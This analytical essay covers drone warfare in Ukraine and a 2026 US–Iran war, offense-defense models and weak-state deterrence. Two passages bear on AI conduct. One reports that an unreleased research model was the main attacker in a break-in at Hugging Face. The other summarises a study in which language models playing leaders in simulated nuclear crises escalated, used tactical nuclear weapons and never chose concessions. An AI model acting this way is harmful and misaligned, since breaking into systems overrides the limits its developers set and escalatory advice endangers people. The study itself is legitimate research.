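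Neither army has had onboard autonomy to itself for long. Kempkey and colleagues cite a December 2023 finding that Russian Lancet drones carried Nvidia Jetson modules to recognise targets in the last phase of an attack. By September 2024, Ukraine's Avengers system was scanning drone video and flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners who want to train AI models for drones. This data may be Ukraine's most durable advantage, because Russia can buy the same chips but not Ukraine's videos, although it has years of its own.

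The air war over Ukrainian cities provides the clearest record of how each side adapted to the other. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks launches and interceptions week by week. Ukraine tested interceptor drones in 2025, and in March 2026 it flew nearly 55 percent more sorties with them than in February. By May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, then noticeably fewer. It was already preparing jet-powered Shaheds, which fly too fast for many interceptors, and it launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July.

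| Advantage | Who had it | In use at scale from | What cut it | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small radio-piloted attack drones | Ukraine | Mid-2023 | Jamming and Russia's own drones, winter 2023–24 | Half a year |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia | Mid-2024 | Ukraine's own, mid-2025 | One year |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine | March 2026 | Jet-powered drones, June and July 2026 | Three to four months |
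| Jet-powered drones | Russia | July 2026 | Better Ukrainian defences, December 2026 | Five months, and only partly closed |

The dates for small attack drones and fibre-optic drones are approximate because neither army announced when it had enough of them. Russia opened two of the four leads in the table, which is evidence against the belief that necessity makes only the weaker side inventive.

The interception rate makes Ukraine's recovery against Russia's jet drones look better than it is. In September Russia launched 2,730 of them and Ukraine stopped about 55 percent (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*), so about 290 a week got through. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent and missed 255 (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*), so Russia must have launched about 1,100, up from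 about 640 a week in September. Ukraine was shooting down more than twice as many jet drones as before, but the number that got through had fallen by only about a tenth.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that the interception rate was 80 percent and that ordinary Shaheds were no longer a problem. F-16 fighters make 40 percent of the kills against jet-powered drones, and Ukraine is running short of the missiles they fire. Cheap interceptors do nothing against ballistic missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 26 of them, or 8 percent, from September to November, which implies that Russia fired about 325. The UN counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025.

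Russia has more trouble spreading skill than building drones. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes Russia's attempt to expand its elite drone units under a central command. Horowitz's distinction between money and organisation holds up well here, because a factory can double its output in a year, but training crews to work as well as Rubicon's takes longer.

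### An American Shahed

The United States copied a cheap Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, and then used the copy against Iran. The American drone, LUCAS, closely resembles the Shahed and comes from SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and Central Command set up a unit to use it that December. The unit first fired it in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. That was 41 months after Russia first used Shaheds in Ukraine. Russia, with Iran's help, was building its own within about a year of first using them.

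American engineers could have built a propeller drone with satellite navigation decades ago. The United States probably didn't build one sooner because its forces already had missiles and aircraft that could do the job better at a price the country could afford. Horowitz's point about old forces applies here, because a military with many Tomahawks has less reason to try something cheaper until they run short.

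A LUCAS costs about $35,000, a hundredth of the price of a Tomahawk, but it carries roughly 18 kilograms of explosive and a Tomahawk carries about 450. Each kilogram the drone delivers therefore costs about a quarter as much, though the drone can't break open a bunker. The Pentagon has published little about how many it fired at Iran or what they hit. Still, copying the drone gave the United States a cheap weapon to add to its bombers, satellites and control of the air, none of which Iran could copy.

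### Borrowed parts, satellites and intelligence

Cheap drones are possible largely because Chinese factories already make motors, batteries, cameras and magnets by the million for civilian buyers. Both armies in Ukraine depend on these parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and Harasym and colleagues report that a Chinese state company sent Russia 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre early in 2026. Ukraine assembles most of its drones at home but buys many of the parts, and much of its optical fibre, from China. In May 2025 Zelensky said China had stopped selling Mavic quadcopters to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. If China cut off one side completely, that could probably tilt the drone war more than any single invention has.

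Satellite links create a similar dependence on one American company. Ukrainian units use SpaceX's Starlink service to send drone video and orders. On 24 July 2025 a software fault shut it down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it had failed along the whole front. Russian units had been using smuggled terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked terminals that Ukraine had not registered. In the middle of that month Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance since 2023 by AFP's count. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought the block had helped, though Ukraine may have already planned some of the attacks.

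An ally can also withhold intelligence that a weaker state relies on. On 5 March 2025 American officials confirmed that they had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, to press Zelensky towards peace talks. They resumed sharing it on 11 March. Ukrainian officers told reporters that during the pause they had less warning of Russian bombers taking off and fewer targets for their long-range rockets. In the same week Ukraine lost most of the territory it still held in Kursk, including the town of Sudzha.

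It is hard to say how much of that loss the suspension caused. Russian drones had been hitting the supply road for weeks, and on 8 March Russian soldiers crawled through a disused gas pipeline to attack Sudzha from behind. Nobody has published an estimate that separates these causes, and the pause was too short to show what Ukraine would lose over months. The suspension seems to have affected drones aimed at fixed targets least. On the night of 10 March, while it was still in force, Ukraine launched what was then its largest drone attack of the war against the Moscow region and other parts of Russia. Russia said it shot down 337 drones.

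A weak state can therefore lose an ally's help overnight, while its opponent usually needs months to copy a drone. That help matters most for tracking moving targets and warning of attack, which require satellites and listening aircraft that a drone workshop cannot replace.

### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more, even if neither spends more than the other. Many theorists have instead treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defending ones, $6 million should beat $2 million. When forces are small, the defender cannot cover every place, so the attacker concentrates where cover is thin. At first, more forces on both sides let the attacker send larger numbers through these gaps.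 Later the gaps close, because the defender can cover every place as densely as is useful.

Suppose drones can approach a city through ten corridors, each with room for 100 drones. One interceptor stops one drone in the same corridor. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it divides its interceptors equally among the corridors. The attacker packs its drones into as few corridors as possible. If the attacker has X drones and the defender has X interceptors, where X is a multiple of 100 up to 1,000, then X − X²/1,000 drones get through.

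| Drones, and as many interceptors | Corridors attacked | Interceptors in each corridor | Drones that get through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | 210 | 70% |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 50% |
| 700 | 7 | 70 | 210 | 30% |
| 900 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, a city with 300 interceptors suffers more than twice the damage of a city with 100, although both face an attacker of equal size. In the table, further growth helps the defender only beyond 500. A larger attacker can delay this point but not prevent it. If 1,000 drones attack, 500 get past a defense of 500 interceptors, but none get past 1,000.

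The result depends on the interceptors being reliable. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence works differently, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and a defender cannot fill the sky with missiles that might hit one another. If 60 percent of interceptors succeed and the defender fires one at each drone, 40 of 100 drones get through and so do 400 of 1,000, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker. They think interceptor drones could plausibly favour the defender eventually, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain. Their model also covers only a single raid, whereas Russia attacks again the next night and Ukraine has to replace every interceptor it has used.

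The Ukrainian figures for autumn 2026 could fit either pattern. The share of jets getting through fell by half while the number getting through stayed about the same, as expected near the top of the curve in the example. But Ukraine was also improving its interceptors, which changes the curve itself. The jets had earlier changed it in Russia's favor, because some interceptors were too slow to catch them.

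Garfinkel and Dafoe compare attackers with defenders, not strong states with weak ones. Ukraine is the weaker state and mostly the defender in the air, so a shift towards defence would help it. Iran was also the weaker state, but it was attacking with drones, so the same shift would protect American bases and Saudi refineries in the Gulf. More interceptors worldwide would therefore make it easier for a weak state to survive a drone campaign and harder for it to wage one.

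### What downloadable models add

A government without an AI laboratory can download a language model within months of the release of a comparable closed one. It can use the model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, draft plans and write the software that puts its drone feeds on one map. Help with software may matter most, because a weak state is usually short of programmers. There is little public evidence of armies using downloaded models this way in combat. The best indication comes from the break-in at Hugging Face, where staff used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, Commey reports. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as an unreleased research model that it had been testing, so a free model was good enough to reconstruct what a closed one had done.

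Sorting 17,000 records resembles the work of an intelligence staff. But Hugging Face already had the records, and a weak state may have no satellite or listening post to produce such records. Commey points out that a model can be copied for free, while drones need factories, supplies and crews. Models are therefore the easiest part of military AI to obtain, but they add the least on their own.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because software is most of the weapon. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of running a model through 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in a simulated network attack. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $35,000 price of one Shahed drone would pay for more than 29,000 DeepSeek runs. These model prices leave out people and equipment,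 and they don't show how often a run succeeds against a defended network.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers using cheap open models. Most of them are probably criminals, but a government could use these models too. A rich state has more to lose from cyberattacks because it runs its hospitals, ports and power grid on networked software. For some weak states, then, cyberattack may be the cheapest way to reach an enemy's home territory.

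Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this advantage to shrink as well. If an attacker and a defender independently search software with 100 unknown flaws and each finds 10, the attacker ends up with about 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25, and if each finds 90, about 9 again. If both sides use the same model, they may also find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But finding a flaw protects an organisation only once it has installed the repair. Rich governments have begun to organise this work. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and to companies that run essential services. It has not said how quickly those flaws are repaired. A poor state is likely to repair its own systems more slowly, and its stronger enemies have the same models.

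### Levelling, then widening

The argument that cheap AI narrows the gap between strong and weak sides is strongest for the early stage of adoption. Iran, Ukraine, the Houthis and Mexican cartels all began using drones effectively without rich-country budgets, while the United States took more than three years to field a copy of Iran's Shahed drone.

Cheap AI may eventually widen the gap between strong and weak states. A 2026 report by RAND, an American research organisation, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, suggests that as AI-enabled drones become cheaper, quantity may count for more, which would favour industrial powers. Russia, for example, builds Shaheds in a vast complex at Alabuga, to which North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers, and China sells it the electronics. A strong state can also use cheap drones alongside weapons that the weaker side cannot match, as the United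 States did with its LUCAS drones and Russia does with Shaheds and ballistic missiles.

In Ukraine, the weaker side has kept part of its gain from drones even though Russia now has them too. According to Dowling, drones make the ground dangerous for up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, compared with 10 to 20 kilometres earlier in the war. Russia has far more drones than it had in 2023, but its armoured columns still can't cross that strip in daylight. Commey thinks Ukraine's initial advantage wore away once both sides had drones. That is true of the weapons themselves, but a front that neither side can cross easily still helps a defender who wants to keep its territory.

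How long a lead lasts matters less in a short war. The American bombing of Iran lasted 38 days, far too short for either side to design, build and distribute a counter to a new weapon, so each fought mostly with what it had in February. In a war like that, a weak state gets the full benefit of any surprise it has prepared, but only once. Ukraine, in its fifth year of war, needs a new counter every few months, and in the meantime it depends on its allies for F-16s and missiles to stop threats that its own drones cannot.

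## Can a weaker state still deter a stronger one?

A secret weapon can surprise an attacker, but it cannot deter the attack, because the attacker doesn't know about it. Iran's main weapons were well known. It had the largest missile force in the Middle East and had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, but the United States and Israel attacked anyway. Iran then used both well enough that the war was still going on nine months later. Weak states can probably still deter some invasions, and perhaps a second long bombing campaign, but they have little that will stop a strong state from starting a war it expects to be short.

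### What each kind of deterrence needs

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, for example by mining a beach. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attacker able to win but threatens it with losses greater than its gains, for example by aiming missiles at its refineries.

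Cheap drones have made denial easier against an army that has to cross open ground, as in Ukraine, but they offer little defence against bombers. American aircraft broke most of Iran's air defences in about four days. A state in that position can deter only by threatening punishment.

To punish an attacker, a weak state needs weapons that survive the opening strikes and commanders who can still use them after its leaders are dead. The attacker also has to believe beforehand that it will be punished. Surveillance software threatens the weapons and the commanders. It can weaken the attacker's belief too, since a government that trusts its software may expect to destroy the weapons before anyone can fire them.

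### Finding the launchers

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that weapons are getting harder to hide. It covers nuclear forces, which states protect by hardening them, hiding them or building many. Lieber and Press calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 80 percent in 2017, largely because of better accuracy. They argued that sensors were likewise making concealment less effective. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, drones can watch a road for a day, and intercepted signals narrow the search. Their test case was North Korea's truck-mounted missiles.

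AI strengthens this argument because radar images are useless until someone examines them, and AI can help examine them. But the weaker state can dig more tunnels, build decoys, jam the radar and shoot at the drones. An attacker hunting nuclear missiles also has to destroy nearly all of them at once.

The American bombing of Iran in 2026 was the largest test so far, though it used conventional bombs. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, describes classified American assessments from early May, less than a month after the ceasefire. According to these assessments, Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and about 70 percent of its missiles. It had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, and about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities nationwide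 were at least partly usable, which may include sites with only one cleared entrance. The White House rejected the findings and repeated Trump's claim that American forces had crushed Iran's military.

Surveillance had little to do with why most of the underground sites survived. Tunnel entrances don't move, and American planners knew where many of them were. But they had few bombs that could reach a deep tunnel, and they wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China, so they often sealed the entrances and left the missiles inside. A report on the website of KQ2, a local American television station, describes aircraft going back to bomb the bulldozers that Iran was using to reopen the entrances. By May, Iran's crews had evidently cleared entrances faster than the aircraft could bury them.

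The trucks were more of a search problem. Two sources for the KQ2 report said Iranian crews had been good at firing and moving, which made the launchers hard to track. If each launcher left its tunnel ten times during the 38 days, losing 30 percent of them overall would mean losing about 3.5 percent on each trip. The true rate was probably lower, because bombs must also have destroyed some launchers underground. This is better than the coalition's record against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, but a crew with about a one in thirty chance of losing its launcher on each trip can still operate for weeks.

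American intelligence also struggled to count Iran's remaining missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the stock before the war at roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles. If 70 percent remained, only about 750 were gone, yet Feldstein counts more than 1,300 fired before the ceasefire. New production and differences in which missiles each source counted might explain part of this large gap. In November, officials estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 missiles remained but said they had low confidence in that range because missiles in storage are hard to track, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

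Iran has been replacing some of what it lost. Anadolu Agency's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) describes satellite images of underground bases and factories under repair in July. Croucher's *How Iran can still build missiles* (2026) cites a Western official's estimate of up to 50 new missiles a month, about half the rate before the war. At that pace, replacing 750 missiles would take 15 months. Iran depends on parts it stockpiled earlier or still buys abroad through front companies, and the stockpile will run out. Lamson, in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (2026), is more doubtful about how far Iran can recover.

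Lieber and Press could fairly reply that nuclear warheads would have destroyed the tunnels that ordinary bombs only sealed. But a strong state is very unlikely to use nuclear weapons on a country that has none, so the Iranian result is the better guide to most unequal wars. Iran lost a good part of its missile force but kept enough to go on fighting.

### Losing the leaders

Iran's leaders turned out to be easier to hit than its missiles. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and in March Israel killed Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander running the closure of the strait. Data fusion is well suited to finding leaders because they have to meet people, travel with guards and pass on orders, all of which leave traces. Yet Iran launched one of its heaviest barrages the day after Khamenei died, and the strait stayed closed after Tangsiri's death.

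In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards reorganised into provincial commands, each meant to fight on if it lost contact with Tehran. But a missile unit that can act after the country's leaders are dead can also break a truce that they want to keep while alive. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this problem for nuclear forces as the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to fire when ordered and never otherwise, and measures that secure one tend to weaken the other.

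Venezuela either had no comparable plan or did not follow it. Its armed forces did not fight on after Maduro's capture, and his deputy negotiated. The difference between the two countries was in their politics and organisation, which satellites cannot measure well in advance.

### The strait as a threat and as a weapon

Iran's threat to close the Strait of Hormuz did not deter an attack, but closing the strait was an effective weapon afterward. Suppose an attacker values its aims at 100, expects to lose 40 in the fighting, and would lose another 100 if the strait closed. Attacking looks worthwhile unless the attacker thinks the chance of closure is above 60 percent. Iran had made the threat many times without carrying it out and had left the strait open even while under attack in June 2025, so Washington had some reason to think closure was unlikely.

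Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and more than a hundred ships a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Elwelly and Alashray (2026), in *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*, write that Iran threatened to strike any vessel crossing without its permission, which drove traffic down and the price of oil up. Tanker traffic had recovered to about 40 ships a day by early July (CNA, *Tanker traffic slows in Strait of Hormuz after US and Iran clashes*, 2026). The truce then broke down, and by 6 September, after both sides had attacked tankers, an average of only 10 commodity ships a day were crossing (The Straits Times, *Hormuz traffic dips to lowest since May*, 2026). The two counts cover slightly different ships, but the fall is clear.

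American bombing could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. During the spring campaign, officials acknowledged privately that they could not promise to reopen it before the war ended, according to KQ2, which also reported that many of Iran's coastal cruise missiles might have survived because they had not been the main target. American aircraft were still hitting cruise missile sites along the coast in early December, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran also claimed that more tankers were hitting sea mines despite American military protection, according to the headline of CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

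Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, calls the Strait of Hormuz the country's most significant source of leverage in *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026). State media has an incentive to say so, but Washington's demands also suggest that the strait gives Iran leverage. By July, American negotiators wanted Iran to pledge publicly not to attack ships or charge tolls, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

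### Would it deter a second attack?

In the example above, an attacker that now thinks closure is almost certain would not attack. Events since April only partly fit this. American forces struck Iran again in June, July and December, but they have not repeated anything like the 38-day campaign. Fear of further damage to the oil market may explain the restraint, as may a shortage of missiles. By May the United States had fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number it had left. The restraint may not last. In early December Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

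Punishment also deters less once it has been used. The strait is already nearly closed, so a new campaign would expose the United States to less further harm from a closure than the first did. To restore the threat, Iran would have to let ships back in and give up its current leverage. Importers also adapt by using pipelines, other suppliers and stored oil. If this cut the harm from a closure in the example from 100 to 50, the attack would be worthwhile even if closure were certain.

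Few weak states sit beside a major shipping route, as Egypt does with the Suez Canal and Indonesia and Malaysia do with the Strait of Malacca. The Houthis used a small force to disrupt shipping near the mouth of the Red Sea. But a weaker state's location can help it if anything the attacker values is within range. North Korea has kept artillery close enough to hit Seoul for decades, and Ukraine flies drones at refineries deep inside Russia. Drones with a range of 2,000 kilometres put such targets within reach of more states, although a country facing the United States from far away and surrounded by friendly states may still have nothing useful to hit.

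Hitting the attacker's partners can turn bystanders into enemies. Iran struck Gulf states that had not joined the bombing, and their air defences helped to stop its drones. Iran may still have gained something. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported in June that Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in the American security guarantee, which gave Iran an advantage.

### The bomb, or a protector

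If strong states can find and bomb conventional forces this easily, weak ones have more reason to want nuclear weapons. Iran's enemies attacked it twice in under nine months when it had no nuclear weapons, while the United States has not attacked North Korea, which has them.

A nuclear force needs far fewer surviving missiles to deter an attack than a conventional force, which could do little after losing nine-tenths of its strength. If a state has ten nuclear missiles, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving a first strike, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent. With thirty missiles, it is 96 percent. These figures hold only if each missile's survival is independent of the others', but one broken code could expose the whole force.

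Iran's behaviour in 2026 is evidence of an incentive to build nuclear weapons, though not yet of a decision to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. The Islamabad talks in April lasted 21 hours and ended without agreement on the nuclear issue, according to Axios' *Trump announces naval blockade on Iran after peace talks collapse* (2026). Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden on religious grounds, but his son may not feel bound by that. However, regional officials told reporters that Iran would restate its commitment not to develop a weapon, according to a Council on Foreign Relations news summary.

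The same war supports the opposite lesson at least as well, because Iran's nuclear programme was a main reason for both attacks. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a weak state with a powerful enemy and no protector has strong reasons to want a bomb but little chance of finishing one, because the enemy can attack before it is built. Software that helps find missile tunnels can also help find centrifuge halls. Better surveillance may therefore increase a weak state's desire for a bomb and also make one harder to build.

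Nuclear weapons do not stop every attack. Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region, and India bombed targets in Pakistan in May 2025. Iran has fired missiles at Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do seem to deter attempts to overthrow the government, which is the threat that Iran's rulers faced in 2026.

A weaker state can find a protector faster than it can build a nuclear bomb. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, eight days after Israel bombed Qatar, which hosts a large American base. But such protection often fails. Russia's partnership treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, contained no promise to fight, and Russia did not fight. Kempkey and colleagues cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41 percent of them, the adversary escalated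 anyway. This probably overstates how often guarantees fail, because the study includes only crises in which someone was already threatening the ally, and so misses guarantees that prevented a crisis from starting.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how frontier language models behave in a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed powers. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader was willing to take risks. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The scenarios ranged from tests of an alliance to threats to a regime's survival.

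On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

Each model played 14 sides in all. The counts below follow from Payne's percentages.

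| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline, using them in all eight games with a deadline and in one of the six without.

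The games are weak evidence about governments. Nobody dies in them, no cabinet, general or ally can object, and the scenarios reward holding territory. Both players were superpowers, so the inequality was much smaller than between the United States and Iran. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the games cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Real leaders do back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results bear more on the advice an officer might get from a language model as an ultimatum runs out.

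### How small wars draw in great powers

A weak state that finds a protector may bring two great powers into the same war. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk into four factors that can be multiplied to show which matter most: how often small wars occur, how often great powers take opposite sides in them, how often that leads to escalation, and how often governments fail to calm the escalation. As an invented example, if there were 60 small wars a year, great powers took opposite sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those escalated, and governments failed to calm 10 percent of the escalations, there would be 0.03 great-power wars a year. If AI raised the escalation rate to 8 percent and the failure rate to 20 percent, the result would more than triple.

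In the first pathway to great-power war, patrons support opposite sides and their forces meet by accident, or a treaty obliges one of them to fight. The South China Sea is the most acute case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have rival great-power patrons, and at least six outside states supply the sides in Sudan's civil war. Autonomous weapons could hit a patron's forces by mistake, and faster decisions leave patrons less time to contact each other. Kempkey and colleagues call it "somewhat likely" that this pathway raises the risk of great-power war, but say the increase may be small.

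Small wars can also damage relations between great powers far from the fighting. After military coups in the Sahel, the new rulers expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Rivals can probe the new, untested guarantees that such changes produce, while AI-generated disinformation makes crises harder to interpret. The paper rates it "likely" that small wars become more destabilising in this way. It gives the same rating to a third effect, that small wars speed up military competition in AI by serving as testing grounds. It leaves open whether this competition makes war more likely, which depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

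These ratings indicate direction but not size, and the paper does not estimate the risk of great-power war itself. It judges overall that more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely as AI advances. The paper says it uses the British government's scale of probability terms, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent, but "somewhat likely" is not on that scale.

The Cold War is the main evidence against the paper's worry that proxy wars could escalate into direct war between great powers. It produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management, helped by decisions that took hours and by patrons who kept some distance from the forces they backed. They also point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and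 1984. Even 40 proxy wars without escalation would be consistent with a chance of escalation of about 7 percent for each. American and Chinese troops also fought each other in Korea, which many scholars count as a great-power war.

The war in Iran has so far followed the Cold War pattern. Russia probably helped Iran with targeting, and the American blockade, which more than 20 warships were enforcing in May, put the United States at odds with China and other buyers of Iranian oil. But there has been no public report of American forces fighting Chinese or Russian forces over the conflict.
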